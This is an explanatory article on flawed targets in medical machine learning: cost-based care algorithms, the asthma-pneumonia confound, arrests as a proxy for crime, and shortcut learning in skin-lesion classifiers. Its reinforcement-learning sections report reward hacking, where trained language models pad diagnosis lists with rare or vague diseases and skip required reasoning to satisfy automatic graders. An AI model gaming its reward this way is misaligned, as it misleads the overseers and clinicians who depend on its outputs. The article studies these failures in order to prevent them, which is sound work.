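Each model did best on its own target, so the developers could not have chosen a target by comparing accuracy. The models differed by only three to four percentage points on each of the first three measures, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom. The model trained on chronic conditions also captured almost as much of the avoidable costs as the one trained on total costs, and avoidable costs matter most to a programme that works mainly by preventing emergencies.

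Doctors' judgement did not make up for the choice of target. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black (another table in the paper gives 18.2%). Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and by the researchers' test the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each score band would have given 26.9%.

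These findings come from one hospital, but the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then jointly tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. An improvement on this measure of health was to be expected, because the new target included a prediction of health. The experiment shows that the fault was in the target and that the existing software could be retrained with a better one, but it doesn't show how many patients would have been healthier as a result.

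### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and safer for that group. One method, which produced written rules, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in the lecture slides *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

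The target, death, was the outcome that the hospitals cared about, and their records of it were presumably accurate. But those deaths occurred under the care that patients received at the time, so the models estimated

P(death | patient's features, usual care)

while the decision about admission depends on

P(death | patient's features, treated at home).

In an invented example, suppose that pneumonia kills 20% of patients with asthma who stay at home and 5% of those who go to intensive care, and that hospitals send all of them to intensive care. The records then show a 5% death rate for patients with asthma, compared with about 11% for all patients in the real data. A model that fits the records well will recommend sending patients with asthma home, where 20% of them will die instead of 5%.

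The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers chose not to use them on patients. They inferred that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they knew several ways to correct, but they worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They used logistic regression instead, a simpler method that gives each feature one visible weight, even though its AUC on one dataset was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the neural network.

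Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, using a model that people can inspect but that is more flexible than logistic regression:

log-odds of death = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

*β*₀ is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age or temperature, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a map for a pair of features. The model had 46 single features and 10 pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56 graphs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a more opaque method. Making the model readable did not reduce accuracy here.

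In the asthma graph, as before, asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. Other graphs showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk, explains that the original project missed the chest-pain pattern because its rule-based method produced no rule about it. Even when a model is readable, someone who knows medicine has to interpret it, and a treatment effect that looks medically plausible could still go unnoticed on a graph.

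An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma graph to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Setting it to zero only stops the model from treating asthma as protective. The size of any increase has to come from medical knowledge, since the records contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. Deleting the asthma feature and retraining may work less well, because correlated features, such as wheezing, could take over part of its effect. The usual test set cannot confirm any of these repairs, because its patients with asthma received the same intensive care as those in the training data.

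The care-management software needed a different target, which was available in the same records. For pneumonia, the records can't contain the right target, because nobody can record whether a patient who received intensive care would have died without it. The audit that exposed the cost target would also miss this fault. The pneumonia model would pass a comparison of recorded deaths among patients with equal scores, because those with asthma would die about as often as the others.

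Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) group both faults, along with selective labels, where the outcome is known only for some people, under the name "target variable bias". *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines selective labels in models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from an electrocardiogram. Observing the outcome only in a selected group can make part of the target look predictable from the electrocardiogram even when the link is weak.

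### Re-arrest as a measure of reoffending

American courts and parole boards use risk scores to help decide whom to release. They want to know who will commit another crime, but the scores predict who will be arrested for one.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score used in Broward County, Florida, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel published a rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Defenders of COMPAS argued that unequal error rates do not prove bias and that a score is fair if it means the same probability of re-arrest for both groups, as COMPAS scores did. *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) made a similar case for a score used with federal offenders after conviction. Among 34,794 offenders, a given score meant the same probability of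 a new arrest for Black and white people. Black offenders had higher scores on average, and criminal history accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Lowenkamp nonetheless advised against using the score for sentencing or release decisions until someone had studied it in those settings.

The cost-predicting software passed the same kind of test, with costs in place of arrests. Equal probabilities of re-arrest are good evidence of fairness only if arrests reflect crimes equally well in both groups. Defenders can point to evidence that they do, at least for violent crime. The racial make-up of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that of people arrested, and police have less discretion over arrests for violent crimes than for minor ones. Earlier studies also found that Black violent offenders were, if anything, less likely to be arrested than white ones.

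Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested whether arrests are a valid proxy for offenses by calculating the share of violent crimes that led to an arrest. They used about 3.5 million crimes that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each crime had one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white.

| Crime | White offenders | Black offenders |
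|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

These figures support the defenders on one point, since police did not arrest Black offenders more often for the violent crimes they knew about. A score trained on those arrests would tend to understate Black offenders' risk relative to white offenders', the opposite of the usual criticism. For drug and traffic offences, which police pursue more on their own initiative, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. The direction of the error therefore depends on which arrests the score predicts.

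Much of the racial gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, where 89% of the recorded offenders in simple assaults were Black, 26% of these assaults led to an arrest. Around Nashville, where 57% were Black, 54% did. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. A person's measured risk of reoffending would therefore depend partly on where they lived.

The type of crime mattered even more. Averaged across states, 29% of rapes and 63% of aggravated assaults led to an arrest. If one man has a 30% chance of committing a rape and another has a 30% chance of committing an aggravated assault, their chances of re-arrest are about 9% and 19%. A score that predicted re-arrest perfectly would rate the first man less than half as dangerous as the second.

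The arrest rates are probably too high, because they leave out crimes that nobody reported to the police. Fogliato and colleagues also found that the estimated effect of an offender's race changed, and sometimes reversed, depending on which crimes were sampled. They conclude that these data alone cannot correct the scores.

### How to audit a target

An audit of a target begins before anyone analyses data. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advises developers to write down what information an ideal algorithm would give the person making the decision. Brookings calls the gap between this ideal target and the actual one "label choice bias". Writing down the ideal target would be equally useful for rewards in reinforcement learning.

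The auditors then look for a measure of the ideal target whose errors have different causes from the actual target's errors. The number of doctor's visits would be a poor check on costs, because someone who cannot reach a clinic has both few visits and low costs. Blood pressure and blood sugar are better checks. Finally, the auditors compare this measure between patients from different groups who have equal scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. A difference means that the score understates need in one group, even if it predicts the actual target well in both.

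Simpler fairness checks can miss the problem. One such check compares the share of each group that the software selects. Black patients made up about 12% of the hospital's sample and 17.7% of those automatically identified, so the software would have appeared to favour them. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, argue that standard checks of this kind could not have flagged the software, and the hospital's figures support their argument. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a review, suggests however that a metric independent of the model's accuracy, as this one is, might have exposed the cost target earlier.

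Other researchers have tried to compare targets in advance. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares costs and chronic conditions as targets using AEquity, a metric based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among patients at high predicted risk, the metric differed between Black and white patients by 0.47 when total costs defined the risk, but the difference was not statistically significant when chronic conditions did. This agrees with the earlier findings about the same targets. Among patients at lower risk, however, the racial differences remained significant with either target. The metric can help developers compare targets they already have in mind, but they still need to know which quantity they want.

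### If every measure is a proxy

The measures that auditors check against also have faults. A chronic condition enters a patient's record only after a clinician diagnoses it, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* describes how clinicians' judgement and limited resources affect diagnoses. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis were significant predictors. Neither is relevant to stroke, but both are signs that a patient uses a lot of health care, which may also make a stroke more likely to be diagnosed.

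Instruments and laboratory tests can also have this problem. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, have given racially biased readings. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* describes equations for estimating kidney function that British clinicians once adjusted by ethnicity, which may have affected who qualified for specialist care or a transplant. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls measurement bias inevitable.

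The objection weakens the study of care management less than it might seem. If Black patients had less access to doctors, their records probably omitted more of their illnesses, so the real gap in health at equal scores was larger than the measured one. Laboratory results also suggested that Black patients were sicker at equal scores, although these results exist only for patients who were tested. Underdiagnosis is a bigger problem for the proposed repair, since a model trained to predict recorded conditions would also underestimate illness that doctors had missed. An audit can show that one target is worse than another without showing that either is right. Bellibatlu and colleagues make a similar allowance in their framework for evaluating clinical models before use. It grades matters such as performance across groups as pass, fail or inconclusive, but uses the comparison with clinical need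 to diagnose how far the result depends on the proxy.

Even a perfect measure of illness might be the wrong target. Obermeyer and colleagues note that a care-management programme should ideally go to the patients who would benefit most, and that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. Someone with advanced disease could gain less from an extra nurse than someone whose diabetes is starting to get out of control. To find out who benefits most, a health system would have to compare similar patients inside and outside the programme, ideally by assigning some places at random.

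Predicting cost made some sense, because one purpose of the programme was to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that such programmes prevent some emergencies without reducing total costs. A health system that mainly wanted to save money would therefore have had good reason to predict avoidable costs instead, and one that wanted to reach the sickest patients would have done better to predict chronic conditions.

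## Training experiments with medical reward functions

The software that predicted medical costs learned from a fixed set of patients and could only score them. A model trained by reinforcement learning can learn behaviour that no doctor in the records showed, if the reward function scores it highly. A small flaw in the reward can therefore matter more than a similar flaw in a loss function, because training searches for high-scoring behaviour, including behaviour that exploits the flaw.

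*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such exploits into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward favours something the designers do not want, so they have to change the reward. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the training environment has a bug or an omission, such as a simulated patient who cannot die of an overdose, so the designers have to fix the environment.

The medical experiments so far have used simulators, past records, written cases and exam questions, and none of the trained models treated a patient. These experiments can show that a reward function favours bad treatments or answers, but not how many patients would be harmed, because that also depends on how often clinicians follow the model's advice.

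### When a proxy reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and *J* is the average total reward that a policy earns. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

*J*_proxy(B) > *J*_proxy(A) and *J*_true(B) < *J*_true(A).

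Moving from A to B increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. This reversal makes the proxy hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal, so leaving out the kitchen seems safe.

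The proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A always cleans the attic and kitchen, which earns 1 point by the proxy and 2 by the true reward. Policy B cleans the attic and bedroom on 60% of days and does nothing on the rest, so it earns an average of 1.2 points by either measure. B scores higher than A on the proxy, even though A earns more true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Once random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Random policies let those frequencies vary continuously, so outside those two cases, the proxy and the true reward will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

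By this standard, almost any reward a hospital could write is hackable, since none will rank treatments exactly by their effect on patients' long-term health, so the definition can't distinguish good medical rewards from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. Some of the reversals involve policies that training is very unlikely to find.

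### Simulated patients and a simulated epidemic

In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues tested whether training on flawed rewards leads to reward hacking. They wrote these flawed rewards, called proxies, by hand for several simulated tasks, including giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and setting restrictions during an epidemic. In one version of the epidemic task, the true reward included public health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions, but the proxy left out the political cost. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings.

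Pan and colleagues also varied how capable the agents were by changing the size of the network, the length of training, how finely an agent could adjust its actions and how much noise there was in its observations. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some settings, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour past a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply while the proxy reward kept rising.

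A pilot study with a small model may therefore give false reassurance about a reward function. The researchers saw the true reward drop only because they had written it themselves and could calculate it for every agent. A hospital has no such figure and would see only the proxy reward rise.

### Learning to treat sepsis from past records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses for a given patient are uncertain. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the "AI Clinician", a system that learned dosing from the records of intensive-care patients. According to *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026), the system's reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

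A reward based on survival is a single number given after dozens of treatment decisions, so it doesn't show which of them helped. A robust patient can survive poor treatment and a very sick one can die despite excellent treatment, so the system may learn to repeat doses that made no difference. The reward also doesn't measure how well survivors recover, and it includes no penalty for aggressive treatment.

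Critics raised a more basic objection, which is that nobody could judge the learned policy reliably from past records. The doctors in the records were not following it. Researchers therefore estimate its value by giving more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble its recommendations:

estimated value = Σ *w*ᵢ *G*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

*G*ᵢ is the total reward for patient *i*. The weight *w*ᵢ starts at 1 and is multiplied at every step by the probability that the policy would choose the recorded treatment, divided by the probability that doctors would.

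These weights can leave very little evidence. The sepsis data that Xu and colleagues used covered 7,501 patients and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Among survivors, their best policy matched the doctors' choice in about 28% of the hourly steps. If matches were independent from hour to hour, the chance of ten in a row would be about three in a million, so the expected number of patients with ten straight matches would be 0.02. Real matches come in runs, and researchers usually give every treatment some probability so that few weights are exactly zero. Even so, a handful of patients can determine the estimate. Those patients may also have differed from the rest in ways that the records omit, the same problem that made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data.

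### What medR changes

Xu and colleagues replace the survival reward with one that scores each hour of treatment. Their method, medR, uses a "health potential" *Φ*, which is higher when vital signs and laboratory results are closer to normal:

reward = *γ* *Φ*(next state) − *Φ*(current state) − *λ* × (amount of treatment)

Here *γ* is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and *λ* sets the penalty for treatment. Older measurements count for less in *Φ*, since a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is weak evidence of the patient's current condition. *Φ* also shrinks over time to discourage needlessly long stays.

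A simpler reward might give a point for every hour that blood pressure is between 70 and 80. An agent could earn those points by raising the pressure with drugs, or by keeping a patient stable without any recovery. Under medR, keeping a patient stable earns nothing and extra drugs reduce the reward.

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged when designers add the shaping term to a reward that already describes what they want. medR's formula has the same form, but the guarantee doesn't apply because medR removes death from the reward altogether, so the potential itself defines the goal. The agent will pursue normal readings even if they are a poor guide to recovery.

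A language model writes several candidate reward functions in code. The researchers choose among them by checking whether a higher total reward in the records is associated with survival and stable organ function, with recent measurements, and with efficient use of treatment. They tested the method on sepsis, mechanical ventilation (2,168 patients) and continuous dialysis (857 patients). The table gives the estimated value of each policy; higher (less negative) values are better.

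| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded treatment | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Trained on survival alone | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Trained on a hand-written hourly reward | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Trained with medR (reward written by GPT-4) | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

For sepsis, the hand-written hourly reward produces nearly all of medR's improvement over the survival reward, and the 95% intervals for the hourly reward and medR overlap. For dialysis, medR's interval runs from −52.7 to −16.5, too wide to distinguish it from any of the other trained policies. MedR has a clear advantage only for ventilation.

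Xu and colleagues calculated the scores with a further reward function, written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, rather than from deaths or days in hospital. Using a separate model avoids grading a policy on exactly the reward that trained it. But a policy trained on one reward of this type would probably score well on a similar one even if patients were no better off, and the doctors were not trying to score well on it. The main result, that medR beats doctors by 60% to 77%, is therefore weak evidence that it would help patients. Xu and colleagues call for prospective validation before any clinical use.

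### Language models with automatic graders

A language model can write any text as its answer, so training can explore far more options than 25 dose combinations. Developers often use a program or a second language model to grade the answers, because training requires many thousands of them, more than doctors could read.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) offers a simple model of what happens when such a grader is slightly wrong. It splits the reward into two parts:

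*r* = *α* *q* + (1 − *α*) *s*

Here, *q* is the probability that an answer is truly acceptable, *s* is an irrelevant feature that the grader rewards, and *α* is the weight on *q*. Training raises the reward *r* while keeping the model near its original behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*r*/*λ*) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The parameter *λ* measures how strongly training keeps the model near its original behaviour, so a small *λ* means strong pressure to score well.

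In an invented example, a model gives specific diagnoses half the time and vague ones half the time. Doctors would accept 60% of the specific answers and 30% of the vague ones. The grader has *α* = 0.7 but also rewards vagueness, so a specific answer scores 0.42 and a vague one 0.51. With weak pressure (*λ* = 0.3), the share of vague answers rises from 50% to 57%, and acceptable answers fall from 45% to 43%. With the same grader but strong pressure (*λ* = 0.03), 95% of answers are vague and only 31% are acceptable.

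### Rare diseases and vague diagnoses

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) encountered this kind of vagueness in a real training experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They trained a language model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, on 959 written pathology cases. The model first read a patient's history and a description of the tissue, then gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses and asked for further tests. In a second stage, it received test results and had to choose a diagnosis. A larger language model checked whether the list contained the correct disease.

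The researchers found two kinds of reward hacking. The model added rare diseases to its list in every case, because one of them was occasionally right. Some additions were impossible, such as a diagnosis that did not fit the patient's sex. The model also gave broad diagnoses that covered many diseases, and the grader tended to accept these diagnoses as matches.

If a list earns 1 point whenever it contains the right disease, adding another disease can never lower the score. Hua and colleagues used a reward that depends on the position *i* of the correct diagnosis in a list of length *n*:

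reward = exp(−*i*/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(−*j*/*τ*), with *j* running from 1 to *n*

The value of *τ* is 0.8 in the first stage and 1.5 in the second. In the first stage, a correct diagnosis receives a reward of 0.73 if it is at the top of a list of three, and 0.06 if it is in third place. Padding the list from three diagnoses to ten lowers the reward for a correct first choice only slightly, to 0.71. In the second stage, the same padding lowers it from 0.56 to 0.49, which creates a stronger incentive for shorter lists.

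They also subtracted 0.3 points when the grader detected hacking, which it checked for in two ways. The first check looked for contradictions with the correct diagnosis or with basic medical knowledge. The second compared the model's diagnosis with diseases that the original doctors had considered and rejected, because a diagnosis that also matches most of those is too vague to be useful. Only 384 of the 959 training cases listed rejected diseases, so the second check had nothing to compare against in the other 60%.

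The paper's comparisons vary the shape of the diagnostic reward. When any list containing the correct disease earned 1 point, the model named an average of 9.56 diseases, close to the limit of ten in its instructions. With the position-dependent reward, it named 7.39. The share of lists containing the correct disease rose slightly, from 62.4% to 64.8%, and the share of correct final diagnoses rose from 31.4% to 38.2%. The lists became shorter without losing accuracy, which suggests that much of the padding had been useless. Because the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the penalty, they do not show whether it stopped the impossible or vague diagnoses.

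Compared with other models, the trained model was better at listing candidate diseases than at choosing between them. It scored 64.8% on the listing task, about the same as the 63.6% of QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model more than four times its size. On the choosing task it scored 38.2%, well below QwQ-32B's 48.2%. Padding the list can raise the listing score, just as it can raise the reward, because a correct disease counts anywhere in the list.

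Three language models, none of which had graded answers during training, judged the test answers, and a human expert who checked 50 cases substantially agreed with them. During training, replacing the 32-billion-weight grader with a 7-billion-weight one nearly halved the cost of grading but led to severe counting errors and wrong judgments. Only 287 training cases included real medical test results. A simulator filled the gaps by generating results from the correct diagnosis, so these may point to that diagnosis more clearly than real laboratory results would.

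### Penalties for skipping the reasoning

Other developers want a model to explain its answer so that a doctor can check it. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, studied models that answered multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams. They instructed each model to reason inside one marked section and answer in another. Some responses gave only the answer in the reasoning section, and others put the reasoning outside it.

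Tarek and Beheshti combined three terms:

total reward = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The correctness score is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The answer penalty applies when the reasoning section is too similar in meaning to phrases such as "the correct answer is". The structure penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

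The researchers trained two models, each with 3 billion parameters, on 1,000 exam questions, then tested them on 200 questions from the same collection and 200 health questions from a harder one. In the table, the violation rate is the share of responses that broke either rule.

| Model and training | Accuracy, same exam | Violations, same exam | Accuracy, other questions | Violations, other questions |
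|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama, fine-tuned with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen, original | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

The penalties clearly reduced violations for Qwen on both sets of questions. For Llama, they reversed part of the increase in violations that fine-tuning had caused on the exam questions, but on the other questions the version with penalties had the lowest accuracy and the most violations of the three. Qwen's gain in accuracy on the exam may be weak evidence of better medical ability. The original model scored 10%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because it gave answers in the wrong format. Training may mainly have taught it to follow the instructions.

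The violation rate uses the same rules as the penalties, so it can't detect new ways of getting around them. Tarek and Beheshti therefore asked 15 people to compare responses, and report that the participants chose the model with penalties more than five times as often as the original Llama. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of fine-tuning. The statistics are also inconsistent, because a five-to-one preference among 150 judgments would give a chi-square value of at least 27, but the paper reports 13.36.

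Neither penalty depends on whether the reasoning is medically sound or whether the model used it to reach the answer. A model that wrote a few plausible but irrelevant sentences in the right place and then guessed correctly would earn the full reward.

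## Experiments that alter the image or the question

Researchers cannot tell from a correct answer which features of an image produced it. To find out, they can change a suspect feature while keeping the patient's condition fixed, then compare the model's predictions. For example, they can photograph a mole, draw on the skin beside it and photograph it again. The mole has not changed, so a consistent difference between the model's scores must come from the drawing.

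It would not be enough to compare marked and unmarked moles in an archive. Surgeons mark the moles that worry them, so marked moles are more often cancers, and even a perfect classifier would give them higher scores on average. Comparing each lesion with itself removes that problem:

effect of the mark = score(lesion with mark) − score(same lesion without mark)

### Surgical ink beside a mole

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) reports this test on a classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are photographs taken through a lighted magnifier held against the skin. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without marks in gentian violet, a surgical ink. They made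 a third set of images by cropping out the ink, leaving little more than the lesion. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

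Ink raised the melanoma scores, which added 41 false alarms and one correct detection. The AUC fell much less than the specificity. If ink raises the scores of melanomas and moles by similar amounts, most melanomas still rank above most moles, but many more moles cross the fixed threshold. In this experiment, either every lesion in a set had ink or none did. In a clinic where surgeons mark only some lesions, marked moles would be ranked against unmarked melanomas, and the AUC would probably fall further.

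Cropping left only 3 false alarms, compared with 17 in the pictures that never had ink, so it did more than undo the ink's effect. It also removes everything else around the lesion and makes the lesion fill more of the picture. Hermann and colleagues got a similar benefit when they enlarged the birds in their photographs. The result is encouraging for cropping as a precaution, but removing the ink doesn't fully explain it.

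Winkler and colleagues raise the possibility that ink was common in the melanoma images used for training. Heat maps also linked the ink to the false alarms. Both are consistent with a learned shortcut.

### Six designs of scale bar

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) later tested the feature that Novoa had noticed in the Stanford classifier. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, they digitally added six designs of scale bar from different manufacturers to images of 130 lesions, again 107 moles and 23 melanomas. Including the set without bars, they ran 910 images through Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images.

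Without a bar, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87.0%, a specificity of 87.9% and an AUC of 0.953. Four of the six bar designs cut its specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, it flagged all 107 benign moles. It still missed at least one melanoma with every design, since its sensitivity never exceeded 95.7%. Two designs significantly reduced the AUC, one of them to 0.520, barely better than chance.

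Two scale bar designs had no significant effect on specificity. Someone who tested only one of those could have concluded that the classifier was safe to use with rulers. The difference between designs also suggests that the errors depended on how the bar looked, not just on the presence of an unfamiliar object. Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping scale bars out of images meant for such classifiers unless developers have taken specific measures against the effect.

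### Why the errors were false alarms

The added ink and bars mostly caused errors on benign moles, which might have led to unnecessary biopsies. The classifiers already flagged most of the melanomas without them, so a higher score could change few of those decisions. Most benign moles started below the threshold, and a higher score could push them over it.

Suppose that ink adds 2 to the classifier's log-odds of melanoma, and that the classifier flags any lesion with a probability above 0.5. Ink would raise the probability for a benign mole from 0.20 to 0.65, causing a false alarm. It would raise the probability for a melanoma from 0.90 to 0.99, which would not change the decision.

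If a classifier depended on a cue that was then missing, the main harm would be missed cancers. For example, if the clinic in this example inked nearly every lesion, it might raise its threshold to 0.88 to cancel the ink's effect and reduce false alarms. An unmarked melanoma with a predicted probability of 0.80 would then go unflagged. A feature that was more common beside benign moles in training could also cause missed cancers, because adding it to an image would lower the score.

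*Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* tested such a network on ordinary close-up photographs. The network's scores dropped for most kinds of lesion. Sensitivity fell from 88.2% to 60.5%, so it missed about 28 more of every 100 skin cancers. Specificity rose from 69.0% to 79.4%, so it raised fewer false alarms. Close-ups also show less of a lesion's fine structure than dermoscopic images do, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a missing shortcut.

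The ink and scale-bar experiments are weaker evidence about missed cancers than about false alarms. With 23 melanomas, each one accounts for 4.3 percentage points of sensitivity. In the scale-bar study, the 95% interval for sensitivity without a bar ran from 67.9% to 95.5%, so a moderate drop under one of the designs could have gone undetected.

### Removing the lesion

Researchers can also remove the lesion and leave its surroundings, to test whether the rest of the picture predicts the diagnosis. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) did this in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* with images from two widely used collections. They took 2,594 from the ISIC Archive, which gathers images from clinics in several countries, and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, which was designed for teaching.

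The researchers removed information in three steps. First they blacked out the inside of the lesion but left its outline. Next they covered the outline with a black rectangle, which still showed the lesion's size. Finally they enlarged small rectangles to at least 250 by 250 pixels, which hid about 70% of each 299 by 299 image. At each step, they trained and tested a network on images altered in the same way.

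Overall performance fell as the researchers removed more of the pictures, but networks that saw only the edges still did much better than chance. When the pictures were completely blacked out, the AUC was 0.50, which is chance level. For lesions that the Atlas rates as hard to diagnose, removing the lesion made little difference, which suggests that the network had learned little of medical value about them.

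The networks still beat chance when Bissoto and colleagues trained them on the ISIC images and tested them on the Atlas, probably because the two collections share some artefacts. An external test set would therefore not have exposed the problem.

The paper stresses that even the networks with the largest rectangles surpassed the AUC of 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had achieved on intact images. This comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because the dermatologists judged 100 different images, all from the ISIC Archive. The Atlas is also easier in at least one respect, since a standard seven-point checklist, applied to the features recorded for each Atlas lesion, reached an AUC of 0.917. A better comparison is with the performance of a network given completely black images, which contain no information at all.

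Some medical information may also have survived the masking. Lesions too big for the standard rectangle got a larger one, so the biggest lesions remained recognisable. The skin at the edge of a picture might reveal a patient's age or sun damage, both of which affect the risk of melanoma. Bissoto and colleagues think the edges are unlikely to contain useful medical information, since dermatologists' checklists include nothing that the final images still showed.

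A larger qualification is that they trained a new network for each kind of masking. Their experiment therefore shows that the surroundings contain enough information to predict the diagnosis, but not how much a network relies on that information when the lesion is also visible. The ink experiment did test reliance, because it changed the pictures and kept the same classifier.

A second set of experiments partly filled this gap. Bissoto and colleagues gave a network the full images plus maps of five structures that dermatologists look for, such as globules and streaks. The maps did not improve its performance. Networks trained on the maps alone predicted the recorded diagnosis less well than networks trained on images with the lesion blacked out, which showed only healthy skin and whatever lay on it. The maps are less detailed than a dermatologist's own assessment, so their quality may partly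 explain this result.

*Mask of Truth* describes a similar approach for chest X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye. Masking gave strong evidence of shortcut learning on the chest X-rays, but the AUC showed no evidence of it for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. The glaucoma result is only partly reassuring, because a network can use the wrong feature within the right part of the eye, and covering the whole region cannot distinguish this from using the right feature.

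### Predicting diet from a knee X-ray

Another way to look for shortcuts is to keep the images unchanged and train a model to predict something they should not show. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital network, did this in a study reported by Medical Economics (2024). They trained neural networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large research project on joint disease, to predict whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans.

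The predictions were better than chance. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate and notes that misleading heat maps accompanied the predictions. A heat map that highlights part of a knee can look like an explanation even when the target has nothing to do with knees. This is a reason to rely less on the heat maps in the ink study than on its comparison of paired photographs, which is much stronger evidence.

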